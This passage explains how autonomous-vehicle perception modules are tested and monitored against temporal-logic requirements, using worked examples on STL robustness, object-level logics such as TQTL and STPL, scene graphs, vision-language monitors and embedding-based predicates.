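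An online monitor runs while the trace is still growing, so it often has no verdict yet. It can report a violation of "always" immediately, but it can confirm that the formula holds only when the trace ends. It can confirm "eventually within 0.5 s" as soon as a detection occurs, but it can report a violation only after the half second has passed. In the running requirement, a pedestrian who has been in the path for 0.3 s without being detected has not yet caused a violation. If the module detects her at 0.4 s and loses her at 0.7 s while she is still in the path, the violation is certain at 0.7 s.

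The robustness degree can make these interim verdicts more informative. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) extended it to unfinished traces. In the example with true gaps, the first frame limits the final value to at most 4, the second to 2, and the third to −0.5, which settles the verdict before the last frame arrives. A limit that falls toward zero can also serve as an early warning.

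When a recording ends before a requirement's deadline, the monitor needs a convention for judging the requirement. Under the one Maler and Ničković use, an "eventually" requirement is met only if the event happens before the recording ends. If a pedestrian steps into the path 0.2 s before the end and is still undetected when the recording stops, the monitor reports a violation, even though the module had 0.3 s left to detect the pedestrian. Engineers who test on short clips may prefer to exclude such cases.

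### Falsification

VerifAI's search for simulated runs that violate a formula is an example of falsification. After each run, the search program uses the robustness degree to choose the next conditions, searching for the lowest value. Any run with a negative value is a counterexample. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) still states the problem this way. Its running example is a simulated automatic transmission, where the search varies only the throttle and the brake.

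*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) notes that there are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible color images of 1000 by 600 pixels. Practical searches over the inputs to a vehicle with a camera therefore vary a few properties of the scene, such as positions, speeds and colors, and the simulator generates the images.

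The search works best when the robustness degree changes gradually. If a gap shrinks from 9 to 7 m, the search is making progress. A predicate such as "detected" has no natural distance from its threshold, and the +1 or −1 that software can assign it doesn't show how close the detector came to failing. Formulas about the whole vehicle are easier to search with because they usually contain distances. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that engineers use falsification mainly to test whole systems and must design the specifications by hand.

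A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists. In general, no algorithm can decide whether every possible run satisfies the formula.

### A test with a learned pedestrian detector

Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, applied this method to a simulated car with a camera and SqueezeDet, the detector that Fremont and colleagues tested. Tuncali and colleagues trained the detector further on images from their simulator and connected it to their own simple planning and braking software. In the main scenario, a pedestrian walks out in front of a parked car and crosses the test vehicle's path.

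The tests varied the vehicle's speed (10 to 30 m/s) and position in its lane, the pedestrian's speed (1.5 to 6 m/s), the model and color of the parked car, and the colors of the pedestrian's shirt and pants. The combination of colors affected what the network detected. In one set of images, it detected both the pedestrian and a blue car. When the car and the pants were white, it missed the car. With a different model of white car, it missed the pedestrian instead.

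Because of such interactions, the team began with a covering array, a compact set of tests that includes every combination of values for any small group of parameters. Its 195 tests covered every three-way combination of the two speeds, the lane position and the car model, and every two-way combination of the rest. The team then searched from the tests that had come closest to a violation, running at most 300 extra simulations per formula.

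| Requirement | Violations in the 195 tests | More found by the search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vehicle never collides | 67 | 5 |
| No visible object stays undetected for longer than a set time | 65 | 8 |
| No collision follows shortly after a period of poor detection | 67 | 12 |

"Poor detection" means that the object is visible, but the module either misses it or misplaces it by more than a set distance. The last requirement can be violated only by a collision. The same 195 runs produced 67 violations of it and 67 collisions, so every collision followed a period of poor detection. Tuncali and colleagues caution that this is a correlation and does not show that perception caused the crashes.

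Some of the crashes may have been unavoidable. In the scenario, the vehicle is 1.4 s from impact when the pedestrian is directly in front of it. At 30 m/s, it covers 42 m in that time, but it needs about 64 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s². A car that began braking only then could not stop in time, however good its detector. Tuncali and colleagues acknowledge that "never collide" is too strict when a search can steer other road users into the vehicle. The 34% collision rate also depends on the team's simplified driving software and, like the 2% failure rate in the track study, on the chosen ranges.

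The detection requirement has a weakness of its own. Its formula is

G ( (visible ∧ ¬detected) → F[0,t₁] (detected ∨ ¬visible) )

With t₁ set to 1 s, a module that detects a pedestrian in just one frame per second satisfies the formula. The "until" in the running requirement rules out such flicker.

Dreossi and colleagues identify crashes that depend on perception by simulating the vehicle once with a perfect classifier and once with a classifier that is always wrong. If the vehicle is safe in the first simulation and crashes in the second, the outcome depends on the classifier, so they search for misclassified images only under those conditions. They tested this on a vehicle with an emergency braking system approaching a stationary car. The system used radar for distances up to 30 m and a camera with a neural network beyond that. Starting at 27 mph and 45 m away, with the stationary car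 in the middle of the road, the network failed to recognize the car and the robustness degree of "no collision" was −23.86. When the car was moved to the side, the network recognized it and the robustness degree was +9.09.

Other misclassifications did no harm. At 28 mph and 50 m, the vehicle avoided the collision despite the network's error, with a robustness degree of +9.93. Another network misclassified a car less than 5 m away, but this had no effect because the brake does not use the camera at that range. Vehicle-level falsification is thus good at finding the perception errors that matter given a particular vehicle's brakes and controller.

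### What a fixed list of signals cannot express

Hekmatnejad and colleagues write that STL cannot directly express requirements on the perception system itself. Tuncali and colleagues express such a requirement in STL by having their simulator, rather than the logic, decide whether each object is visible and detected, and supply the answers as signals. They also write a separate formula for each object and join the formulas with "and". This works in a simulation with one pedestrian and a known number of cars.

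In a real recording, objects appear and disappear, and their number isn't known in advance. STL cannot express "for every pedestrian in this frame". One workaround is to compute a single summary signal, such as the distance to the nearest object. That is enough for "the vehicle always keeps 5 m from everything", but it doesn't track individual objects. Suppose two pedestrians are in the path, and the module detects only the first in odd frames and only the second in even frames. The signal "a pedestrian is detected" is true throughout, although the module misses each pedestrian half the time.

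Comparing boxes across frames is also hard in STL, because a predicate uses values from a single moment. Hekmatnejad and colleagues want to require, for example, that each car's bounding box overlap its own earlier box by at least 10% of its area over at least three frames, so that objects do not jump around the image. A separate program could match the boxes, compute the overlap and pass it to the monitor as another signal. But that program would then contain most of the requirement, including how to match boxes and what to do when one is missing, and the formula would check only the computed overlap.

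*Formal Requirements Toolkit for Testing and Monitoring Temporal Logic-based Specifications* (Anderson, 2023) presents perception logics alongside STL. These logics include these steps in the formula itself by adding variables that store a time for later comparison and quantifiers over the objects detected at that time.

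## Temporal logics over detected objects and their positions

Researchers at Arizona State University, the University of Southern California and Toyota have built three logics for the output of perception modules, each extending the one before. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL, 2018) has variables for objects and times, so a formula can apply to every pedestrian in a frame. Spatio-temporal Quality Logic (STQL, 2021) can also compare bounding boxes. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL, 2022) can combine an object's boxes from several frames into one region. All three keep "always", "eventually" and "until" from signal temporal logic (STL).

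### Variables for objects and times

Arizona State University's *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, a patent on TQTL, gives the grammar

φ ::= true | π | x.φ | ∃id@x, φ | x ≤ y + n | ¬φ | φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | φ₁ U φ₂

Three parts of it are missing from STL:

- The quantifier ∃id@x, φ is true if some object in the current frame makes φ true. Its counterpart ∀id@x, φ is true if no object in the frame makes φ false.
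- The freeze operator, x.φ, stores the current time as x and then evaluates φ. A later part of the formula can compare its own time with x, as in y ≤ x + 5. The "@x" in a quantifier stores the time at which it picks an object.
- The predicates π use functions of stored objects and times. C(x, id) is the class of object *id* at time x, and P(x, id) is the detector's confidence in it. Because the time is an argument, a single predicate can compare values from two frames.

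Fainekos and colleagues applied a TQTL formula to the output of SqueezeDet, the detector from the Scenic experiments, on a KITTI recording:

G ( x. ∀id@x, ( C(x, id) = cyclist ∧ P(x, id) > 0.7 → G ( y. ( x ≤ y ∧ y ≤ x + 5 → C(y, id) = cyclist ∧ P(y, id) > 0.6 ) ) ) )

If the detector classifies an object as a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, it must continue to classify that object as a cyclist, with confidence above 0.6, for the next five frames. The recording violates this requirement because the detector reports no cyclist in frames 84 and 85. A relaxed version also allows a pedestrian within 40 pixels of the cyclist's earlier position, and the recording satisfies it. Neither check needs ground truth. However, the relaxed version can miss a detector error, because a real pedestrian standing near a cyclist the detector has lost also satisfies it.

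TQTL formulas have a quality value that works like the robustness degree. "For all" takes the minimum over the objects in a frame, and "there exists" takes the maximum. A confidence of 0.65 exceeds a threshold of 0.6 by 0.05, but a class comparison can only pass or fail.

A related language for searching recordings also needed object variables. Its first version could find five consecutive frames that each contain a pedestrian, but could not require the same pedestrian in all five. *Spatio-Temporal Grounding of Large Language Models from Perception Streams* (Anderson, Hoxha and colleagues, 2026) added "for all" and "there exists" to make that possible.

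### Boxes as regions

TQTL formulas can refer to a box's coordinates, but the logic has no operations for the overlap of two boxes. STQL treats a box as the set of points inside it. Its formulas can take unions, intersections and complements of these sets, compare their areas, and test whether a set is empty.

STPL adds temporal operators that act on sets. The spatial "always" gives the intersection of an object's boxes over time, and the spatial "eventually" gives their union. The order of the operators matters. "In every frame, the box is not empty" holds for any object that stays in view. "The intersection of the boxes over all frames is not empty" holds only if some point of the image stays inside the box throughout, so a car that drives across the image violates it. The same operators work on three-dimensional volumes.

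STPL formulas evaluate only to true or false. Hekmatnejad and colleagues leave a numerical version to future work, so a falsification program cannot yet use an STPL formula to measure how close a run came to a violation.

STPL also shortens the notation. After ∀a@x, the terms C(a), P(a) and σ(a) give the class, confidence and box of object *a* in the stored frame. After ∀b without "@", C(b), P(b) and σ(b) give the same attributes of *b* in the frame the monitor is evaluating. A formula can use both forms to compare an object's current values with its earlier ones.

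### A class rule on six frames

The rule that a classified object never changes class becomes

G ∀a@x. G ∀b. ( b = a → C(b) = C(a) )

Hekmatnejad and colleagues proposed a requirement after the Tempe crash that, without its one-second allowance for assigning a class, is as follows. For every object *a* in every frame, any object *b* with the same identity number in that frame or a later one must have the class that *a* had. They tested the full version on six KITTI frames, where SqueezeDet produced these records for object 2.

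| Frame | Time (s) | Class | Confidence | Left and right edges of the box (pixels) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | cyclist | 0.75 | 479 to 690 |
| 1 | 0.04 | cyclist | 0.57 | 493 to 699 |
| 2 | 0.08 | pedestrian | 0.65 | 511 to 724 |
| 3 | 0.12 | cyclist | 0.59 | 493 to 705 |
| 4 | 0.16 | pedestrian | 0.80 | 551 to 658 |
| 5 | 0.20 | cyclist | 0.62 | 506 to 695 |

Starting at frame 0 with *a* = 2, the monitor stores the class "cyclist". Object 2 has that class in frames 0 and 1, but in frame 2 its class is "pedestrian". This makes the inner formula false, so the whole rule is false.

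The class also changes in frame 4, but there it changes because the number 2 has moved to another detection. The box in that frame is much narrower than its neighbors and almost coincides with the box of object 3 in frames 3 and 5. The research team assigned the identity numbers by hand and notes that some objects are not tracked correctly. Object 4 violates the rule in the same way, changing from a pedestrian in frame 0 to a car in frame 3. A violation of the class rule can therefore come from the classifier or from the numbering, and the formula does not distinguish them.

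Comparing boxes between frames catches some numbering errors. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a rule that at least 30% of every object's box must overlap the box with the same number in the previous frame. Object 2 passes in frame 1 with an overlap of 91%. Object 3 fails there because its box jumps from 522–632 to 877–972 pixels, leaving no overlap. The rule misses the error in frame 4 because the narrow box lies entirely inside object 2's previous box.

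The formula printed for this rule is weaker than its description. It requires the previous frame to contain some object *b* such that, if *b* has the same number as *a*, the two boxes overlap. Any object with a different number meets that condition, because an "if" statement is true when its first half is false. Object 3 would pass in frame 1 because frame 0 also contains object 1. Applying the condition to every object *b* in the previous frame fixes the formula.

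Such slips are easy to make. Hekmatnejad and colleagues concede that STPL formulas are complex even for experts, and point to PyFoReL, a Python-like language whose programs translate into valid STPL. Anderson, who helped develop PyFoReL, also found that existing monitors use different symbols for the same operators, so engineers have to rewrite a formula for each tool. A translator can enforce correct syntax, but that would not catch the error in the overlap formula, which is syntactically correct.

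### The running requirement with object variables

The running requirement needs a trace that holds both module output and ground truth. Hekmatnejad and colleagues allow such a mixture, although their own examples always use one or the other. Suppose that truth(g) marks the ground-truth records, and that near(g) is true while *g* is in the vehicle's path and within 40 m. Neither function is built into STPL, but the open-source STPL toolbox accepts user-defined functions. With τ as the current time, the requirement is

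G x. ∀g. ( truth(g) ∧ C(g) = pedestrian ∧ near(g) → F ( τ − x ≤ 0.5 ∧ ( seen(g) U ¬near(g) ) ) )

where seen(g) stands for

∃m. ( ¬truth(m) ∧ C(m) = pedestrian ∧ Area(σ(g) ∩ σ(m)) ≥ 0.5 × Area(σ(g) ∪ σ(m)) )

A pedestrian counts as detected when the module reports a pedestrian *m* whose box sufficiently overlaps hers. The variable *g* has no "@", so near(g) and seen(g) track the same pedestrian from frame to frame. If her ground-truth record ends, near(g) becomes false, just as if she had left. So if a labeler stops labeling her while a van hides her, the module is no longer required to detect her, even though she hasn't left.

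The formula follows each pedestrian separately, so it is false when the module detects one of two pedestrians in one frame and the other in the next. A single "pedestrian detected" signal would miss this failure because it would be true in every frame.

The position of ∃m determines whether the module must also keep her identity number. In the formula above, *m* is chosen afresh in every frame, so the number may change at any time. Moving ∃m in front of the "until" fixes one reported object that must match her until she leaves:

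F ( τ − x ≤ 0.5 ∧ ∃m. ( match(g, m) U ¬near(g) ) )

where match(g, m) is the bracketed condition in seen(g).

The Tempe crash shows the difference if the formulas accept any class and use the weaker "until", which does not require the woman to leave the path. Uber's software treated her as a new object each time it changed her class, including at 1.5 and 1.2 seconds before impact. If the path includes the area she was about to enter, the requirement applied from about 2 seconds before impact. No object that existed during the next half second lasted until the crash, so the stricter formula is false, while the first one is true. If the path means only the SUV's lane, which she entered about 1.5 seconds before impact, both formulas are true because the last new object appeared 0.3 seconds later, within the time allowed for detection.

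### Objects that vanish

A detector may lose an object because something hides it or because the detector made an error. Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote a rule to separate the two cases. If the detector is confident of an object well inside the image and the object is missing from the next frame, another object must have hidden it. In simplified form:

G ∀a@x. ( sure(a) ∧ inside(a) ∧ X ∀c. (c ≠ a) → ∃b. ( b ≠ a ∧ touches(a, b) ) )

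The operator X shifts evaluation to the next frame, where ∀c. (c ≠ a) means that no object has the number *a*. The predicate touches(a, b) is true if the two objects' boxes intersect in the current frame, or if one object's current box intersects the other's box in the next frame.

Touching boxes are weak evidence that one object hid the other, because a flat image does not show which is in front. If the detector loses a pedestrian standing in front of a parked van, the rule accepts her disappearance because her box overlaps the van's. Where the module estimates distance, also requiring *b* to be nearer to the camera would fix this. The rule can also wrongly report a violation when a pedestrian disappears behind a wall or tree that the module does not report as an object.

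The team's best-known result came from applying this rule to KITTI's human labels as if a perception module had produced them. KITTI's labelers marked how much of each object was hidden, and the team checked the label "largely occluded". The monitor found inconsistent labels in 17 of the 21 sequences. In sequence 0008, which has 390 images, it flagged three frames in under two seconds. In each, a car's label changed from "partly occluded" to "largely occluded" in a way that did not fit the other occlusion labels.

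The 17 sequences each had at least one inconsistency, which does not mean that most labels are wrong. In sequence 0008, fewer than 1% of the frames had a problem. The result shows that a formula can check a dataset for errors with little effort, and that human-made ground truth contains errors. An engineer who uses such labels in the running requirement will get a few wrong verdicts from the labels alone.

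### The cost of monitoring

Hekmatnejad and colleagues measured running times on recordings from Berkeley DeepDrive, a public driving dataset, using a computer with a 1.8 GHz Intel i7 processor. The table gives the times for 200 frames with up to 24 objects per frame.

| Requirement | Nested object variables | Set operators | Time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every object stays inside a given rectangle | 1 | 0 | 0.008 |
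| Every object's box stays the same (union over time equals intersection) | 1 | 4 | 0.18 |
| Some object moves right in the next frame | 2 | 0 | 11.3 |
| A vanished object was close to another object | 3 | 0 | 33.7 |
| A vanished object's box touched another box | 3 | 6 | 46.9 |
| Every object's box stays the same (comparison with a stored box) | 2 | 8 | 63.5 |

The running time grows at most in proportion to

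Nᵏ × V × L × T² × K × c

where N is the largest number of objects in a frame, k is the number of nested object variables, V is the number of stored times, L is the length of the formula and T is the number of frames. K is the cost of one set operation, and c is the number of frames that the formula's time limits cover.

The factor Nᵏ arises because the monitor may have to try every assignment of objects to variables. With 24 objects, three variables give 13,824 combinations and four give 331,776. Doubling the number of frames multiplies the bound by four, while doubling the number of objects with three variables multiplies it by eight. In a test on artificial data with 25 frames, the rule about touching boxes took 0.06 seconds with 5 objects, 0.44 seconds with 10, 2.4 seconds with 20 and 20 seconds with 40. Each doubling of the number of objects multiplied the time by between 5 and 8.

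Nested variables have the largest effect on monitoring time as scenes get more crowded, but they did not cause the longest time in the table. The slowest formula has two variables and eight set operators. The paper presents it and the table's second formula as two ways to write the same requirement, yet the slowest took about 360 times as long. Engineers who write STPL formulas therefore need to know something about how the monitor evaluates them, as well as the logic.

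Monitoring arbitrary STPL formulas is PSPACE-hard, so there is almost certainly no algorithm that is fast for every formula. The difficulty comes from the freeze operator, so the team identifies a fragment, called "almost arbitrarily nested", in which a formula never uses a stored time or object inside the scope of another freeze operator. The class rule belongs to this fragment because it stores only one frame. A formula that stores two objects from different frames and later compares a third with both is outside the fragment.

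For formulas in this fragment, the running time grows polynomially with the length of the recording and the number of objects, as long as the number of nested variables is fixed and the software represents regions efficiently. A plain list of rectangles is not efficient enough, because intersecting two regions can produce as many rectangles as the product of their counts, and repeated intersections can make the list grow exponentially. Quadtrees, which divide an image into ever smaller squares only where needed, avoid this growth.

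An online monitor has to finish processing each frame before the next one arrives. PerceMon does this for STQL formulas whose verdict depends on a limited number of past and future frames, and keeps only those frames in memory. Balakrishnan and colleagues connected it to the CARLA simulator, with the YOLO network detecting objects and a separate tracker numbering them. Their two scenarios were a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road after sunset and a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly stepping out. They monitored the overlap rule and a rule requiring any confidently detected object away from the edges of the image to have been in the previous frame too.

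| Average number of objects | Previous-frame rule (ms per frame) | Overlap rule (ms per frame) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

At 25 frames per second, a frame lasts 40 ms, so even the longest time is less than 2% of that. But the time rose by a factor of 27 to 39 when the number of objects doubled from 5 to 10, far more than the factor of four that two nested variables would explain. If it kept rising at that rate, a scene with 40 objects would take about half a second per frame. The experiment measured only speed, not how many real detector failures the two rules catch.

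### Objects that never appear in the trace

Hekmatnejad and colleagues keep their formulas short by assuming that separate components detect, track and classify objects, that the detector always detects objects, and that every tracked object has a unique identity number.

A formula can match objects by position instead of by unique numbers. The paper's version treats *b* as the same object as *a* if their boxes overlap and their classes agree, which works if frames follow one another quickly enough. The class rule must omit the condition on classes, because a formula that matches only objects of the same class can never find a change of class. If the woman's boxes in Tempe overlapped from frame to frame, matching by overlap alone would have exposed the class changes that the new identity numbers concealed. But it also produces false alarms. In frame 0 of the KITTI example, a box labeled "pedestrian"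 lies entirely inside object 2's "cyclist" box, so the rule would immediately report a violation.

The assumption that the detector misses no objects is much harder to drop. In a frame with detected objects 1 to *n*, "for all objects, φ" means φ(1) ∧ φ(2) ∧ … ∧ φ(n). A pedestrian whom the module does not report adds no term to this conjunction. If the module reports no objects, the conjunction is empty and the formula is true because no object violates it, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. A detector that never reports anything would therefore satisfy the class rule, the overlap rule and the occlusion rule on every drive.

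The six KITTI frames show how this can mislead in a less extreme case. They violate the class rule, but an engineer can make them satisfy it by discarding every detection with confidence below 0.85. Only object 1 remains, a car with confidence between 0.88 and 0.92, and its class never changes. The module now passes the test but misses every pedestrian and cyclist. *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, by Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, proposes using TQTL formulas to evaluate detectors. If an engineer ranked detectors by how rarely they violate such formulas, a detector could rank higher by reporting fewer objects.

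Vacuous satisfaction can also affect part of a formula. One of the STPL requirements limits how far the confidence in a pedestrian may fall once it has exceeded 0.8. The six frames satisfy it only because no pedestrian's confidence exceeds 0.8; the highest is exactly 0.80. They also satisfy the occlusion rule because every object is too close to the edge of the image for the rule to apply. A test report should therefore state how often each rule applied as well as whether it held.

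Persistence rules only help with objects that the module detects at least once, because an object it never reports does not trigger them. The previous-frame rule checks backward in time, so it can reveal a late detection. Hekmatnejad and colleagues apply a similar rule to nuScenes, another public driving dataset. Their rule requires a car approaching in the same drivable area to have been present, and farther away, in the previous frame. In their example, a car visible in the camera image has no label in the first frame because no lidar points fell on it. Its label appears in the next frame, which violates the rule.

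To catch a complete miss, a formula has to range over objects from a source other than the detector. The running requirement uses ground truth, the most direct choice. In simulation, a scenario program can also guarantee that there is at least one pedestrian to detect. For real recordings, people have to label the data, so the check works only offline and labeling mistakes can make its results wrong.

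Lidar can provide evidence while the vehicle is driving, but the direction of the rule matters. "Every reported box contains at least one lidar point" finds boxes with nothing in them. Hekmatnejad and colleagues refine this rule to allow an empty box while another car hides the one inside it, since a good tracker remembers hidden cars. To find missed objects, the rule has to run the other way. If software groups nearby lidar points into clusters and adds them to the trace, an engineer can require

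G ∀c. ( cluster(c) ∧ onroad(c) → ∃m. ( detected(m) ∧ σ(c) ∩ σ(m) ≠ ∅ ) )

The rule that every lidar cluster on the road must overlap some detected object can be checked without knowing whether the cluster is a pedestrian or a car. However, spray or exhaust may also form clusters, and the rule does not cover objects without lidar points, such as the car in the nuScenes example.

Another option is to add a second sensor with its own detector and require every object that the radar reports to appear in the camera's output, and vice versa. PerSyS, a monitoring system from 2021, compares outputs in this way and has formal guarantees about the inconsistencies it can handle, though these depend on a correct model of how the outputs should relate. If both sensors miss the same pedestrian, the check still passes. Each of these remedies therefore assumes that at least one source of evidence contains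 the object, which is a weaker assumption than that the detector misses nothing.

*Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (2025) notes that most of these logics rely on the perception module's own labels, confidences and identity numbers. Its requirements instead refer to a network's internal representation of the image, so no detector has to name the objects first. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026), Hoxha, Schön and colleagues keep ordinary STL formulas but train a monitor to estimate the formulas' robustness degrees from images, with statistical guarantees on the error. They tested it on a pedestrian crossing.

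## How the basic terms of a formula get their truth values

A monitor for the example requirement needs a truth value for "pedestrian in the path within 40 m" in every frame. A camera supplies only pixels, so a program has to turn them into true or false, which is called the grounding problem. A simulator can read the value from its own state, and people can label a recording. In *SD4AS*, a dissertation on checking driving rules, Toledo (2025) notes that earlier methods for enforcing such rules on a moving vehicle "take for granted" the values of their predicates.

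There are no labels on the road, so a basic term's truth value has to come from the perception module under test or from another learned model. Either choice makes the check circular. If the module supplies the value, the requirement never applies to a pedestrian whom the module misses or misclassifies, like the woman killed by an Uber test vehicle in Tempe in 2018. If a second model supplies it, that model needs its own specification.

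The effect of a wrong value depends on where the predicate appears in the formula. In G ( *p* → F≤0.5 ( *d* U ¬*p* ) ), wrongly setting *p* (pedestrian present) to false or *d* (detected) to true can hide a violation, while the opposite errors can cause false alarms.

### Scene graphs

A scene graph represents a scene as nodes for its objects and directed edges for the relations between them, such as "car 1 is in lane 2". Nodes can also have attributes, such as a speed or the color of a traffic light. Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs*, proposed monitoring driving rules on this structure. In the language that Toledo's dissertation describes, a query collects a set of nodes and a predicate tests the size of the set:

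hasStop: | relSet(Ego, isIn) ∩ relSet(StopLine, controlsTrafficOf) | > 0

The first set contains the lanes the test vehicle is in, and the second contains the lanes that a stop line controls. The predicate is true if they have a lane in common. Replacing the second set with the lanes that contain pedestrians would give "pedestrian in the vehicle's lane". Temporal operators then combine the predicates, with X for "in the next frame":

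G ( (¬hasStop ∧ X hasStop) → X ( hasStop U (isStopped ∨ G hasStop) ) )

Once a stop line starts to control a vehicle's lane, the vehicle must stop before passing the line, unless the recording ends first. Toledo monitored three driving systems on ten simulated routes each, and the systems broke this rule on 22 of the 30 runs.

The CARLA simulator supplied the graphs, so these monitors made no perception errors. On a real vehicle, any error in the graph would carry over into the verdict. The simulator's graph also includes objects that no sensor could see, such as a pedestrian completely hidden by a truck. An engineer would have to remove these objects before using the graph to test a perception module.

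In *Abstract Scene Graphs*, Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle (2025) write the requirement itself as a graph. An abstract scene graph is a pair (G, D), where G contains typed nodes and relations and D is a set of predicates on their attributes. A scene satisfies it if the scene's own graph has a part that includes the test vehicle, matches G in shape and types, and has attribute values that satisfy D. In one example, a vehicle has to pass an obstacle blocking its lane, and they divide the maneuver into five phases. In the first, the vehicle and the obstacle are in the same lane, at least 5 m apart. In the second, the vehicle changes lanes and must also stay at least 30 m from oncoming traffic.

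The definition requires a matching part to exist, so if the module misses the obstacle, the result is false. With "for all", the check would pass vacuously. The result is also false on an empty road, so another program has to determine when each phase applies. If one obstacle is 8 m ahead and another is 3 m ahead, the check passes because the farther one respects the 5 m minimum. The algorithm avoids this case by assuming that there is at most one match. Searching for a match can also take very long in large graphs, and Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that this limits use on a moving vehicle.

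Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, simplify the graph to a grid of road cells. The operators Front, Back, Left and Right refer to the neighboring cells, and @v moves the point of evaluation to the cell of the vehicle named v. With SV for the test vehicle and POV for another one,

G @SV ¬POV

requires that the two never share a cell. A program generates possible traces and keeps those that satisfy the formula, for example to use as test cases. Two vehicles on a grid of 5 by 3 cells have 15² = 225 joint positions, which gives about 11.4 million traces of up to three steps. If each vehicle can only stay or move one cell forward, at most 225 × (1 + 4 + 16) = 4,725 remain.

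Every named vehicle has exactly one cell at each step of such a trace. This is reasonable for planning maneuvers, but a named vehicle can be missing from a perception module's output, and such a trace cannot represent that.

A predicate can be evaluated exactly on a scene graph, but the graph must first be built from sensor data. Work on recorded driving, such as *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026), also uses scene graphs.

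### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. In *Monitoring Safety Properties for Autonomous Driving Systems with Vision-Language Models*, Toledo, Elbaum and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models can supply the relations in a scene graph. They used the 3D labels in KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo dataset to compute correct answers for 209,590 images. Each answer relates a vehicle, person or bicycle to the test vehicle by direction (left, in front or right) or by distance (within 25 m, 25 to 40 m, or 40 to 60 m).

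They compared four ways of asking. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1.

| Question | GPT-4 Turbo | LLaVA 1.5 | LLaVA 1.5 after training on this task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List all relations in the image | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| 18 yes/no questions about the image | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Describe the object in a given box | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
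| Six yes/no questions about each given box | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.93 |

The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores without extra training probably understate what current models can do. The boxes in the last two rows came from the datasets' labels, so the model did not have to find the objects. Toledo therefore calls those scores an upper bound. The 0.74 score is more relevant for a monitor that has to notice a pedestrian the perception module missed.

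The team then used the best model to monitor three rules on 199 Waymo recordings. The first rule requires the vehicle to be braking if, for two frames in a row, it is traveling at 25 mph or more and anything is within 25 m. The other two use higher speeds and longer distances. Measured against the labels, the monitors found 27 of 34 violations and raised four false alarms.

The monitors raised four false alarms in the 27 cases where there was no violation and the model's answer could have caused an alarm, a rate of about 15%. Counting all 560 correct verdicts of "no violation" lowers the rate to about 1%, but in 537 of those cases the vehicle was below the rule's speed limit, so no answer from the model could have caused an alarm. The rules also don't require the object to be in the vehicle's lane, so many of the "violations" may have been harmless.

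In one missed violation, a car was just under 40 m away, which is the threshold in the running requirement, but the model placed it in the 40 to 60 m band. A monitor could add a safety margin to a measured distance, but a band doesn't show how close the object is to the band's edge. The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of frames. If a model were right in 99% of frames and its errors were independent, it would get all 196 frames of an average recording right only 14% of the time.

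These monitors are also limited to offline use for now. The most accurate version took 5.4 seconds per image. It processed each image separately, so it could not give objects identity numbers or measure their speed.

Newer studies find similar weaknesses:

- In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026), models scored between 0.07 and 0.25 on detecting acceleration and between 0.08 and 0.33 on estimating direction. The best models did about as well as people overall, so part of the difficulty is in the task.
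- *SYMBOLIZER* (2026), a study of robot planning, found that models list the objects in an image reliably but are much worse at the relations between them. An error in the list also carries over to the relations.
- *EmbodimentSemantic* (2026) measured the same gap for robot arms. One model named 97% of the types of relation present in a scene, but its F1 score was only 0.22 when it also had to assign them to the right objects.
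- In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), two models had to judge whether a simulated vehicle's trajectory was unsafe. Unaided, they recognized about 5% and 39% of the unsafe cases. Adding a learned score and calibrating it on labeled examples raised this to 90% and 88%.

The last result suggests that the models' internal representations contain much more information than their answers do.

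### Distances to reference images

In May 2026, *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* introduced Embedding Temporal Logic, whose predicates are defined directly on embeddings. An encoder network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar images usually get nearby embeddings. An engineer chooses reference images of the situation the predicate should describe. The predicate is true if the distance from the current image's embedding to the nearest reference embedding is at most a threshold ε. Its robustness degree is ε minus that distance. The temporal operators are the usual ones.

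In the paper's example, a robot must always leave an object ungrasped. The reference images show the ungrasped object, and ε is 0.409.

| Frame | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to nearest reference | 0.327 | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.427 | |
| 0.409 − distance | 0.082 | 0.035 | 0.006 | −0.018 | **−0.018** |

The robot grasps the object in frame 15, so the formula "always ungrasped" is false. Subtracting the distances gives −0.018, though the paper prints −0.019, probably because it rounded the distances after subtracting. Unlike a gap in meters, this value has no physical meaning, so an engineer can't use it to work out how far the gripper was from the object.

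The threshold comes from labeled recordings. A program can try different values and keep the one whose results best match the labels, or it can use conformal prediction to choose a threshold that should rarely miss a true case. Either way, this approach needs ground truth too, but only before deployment.

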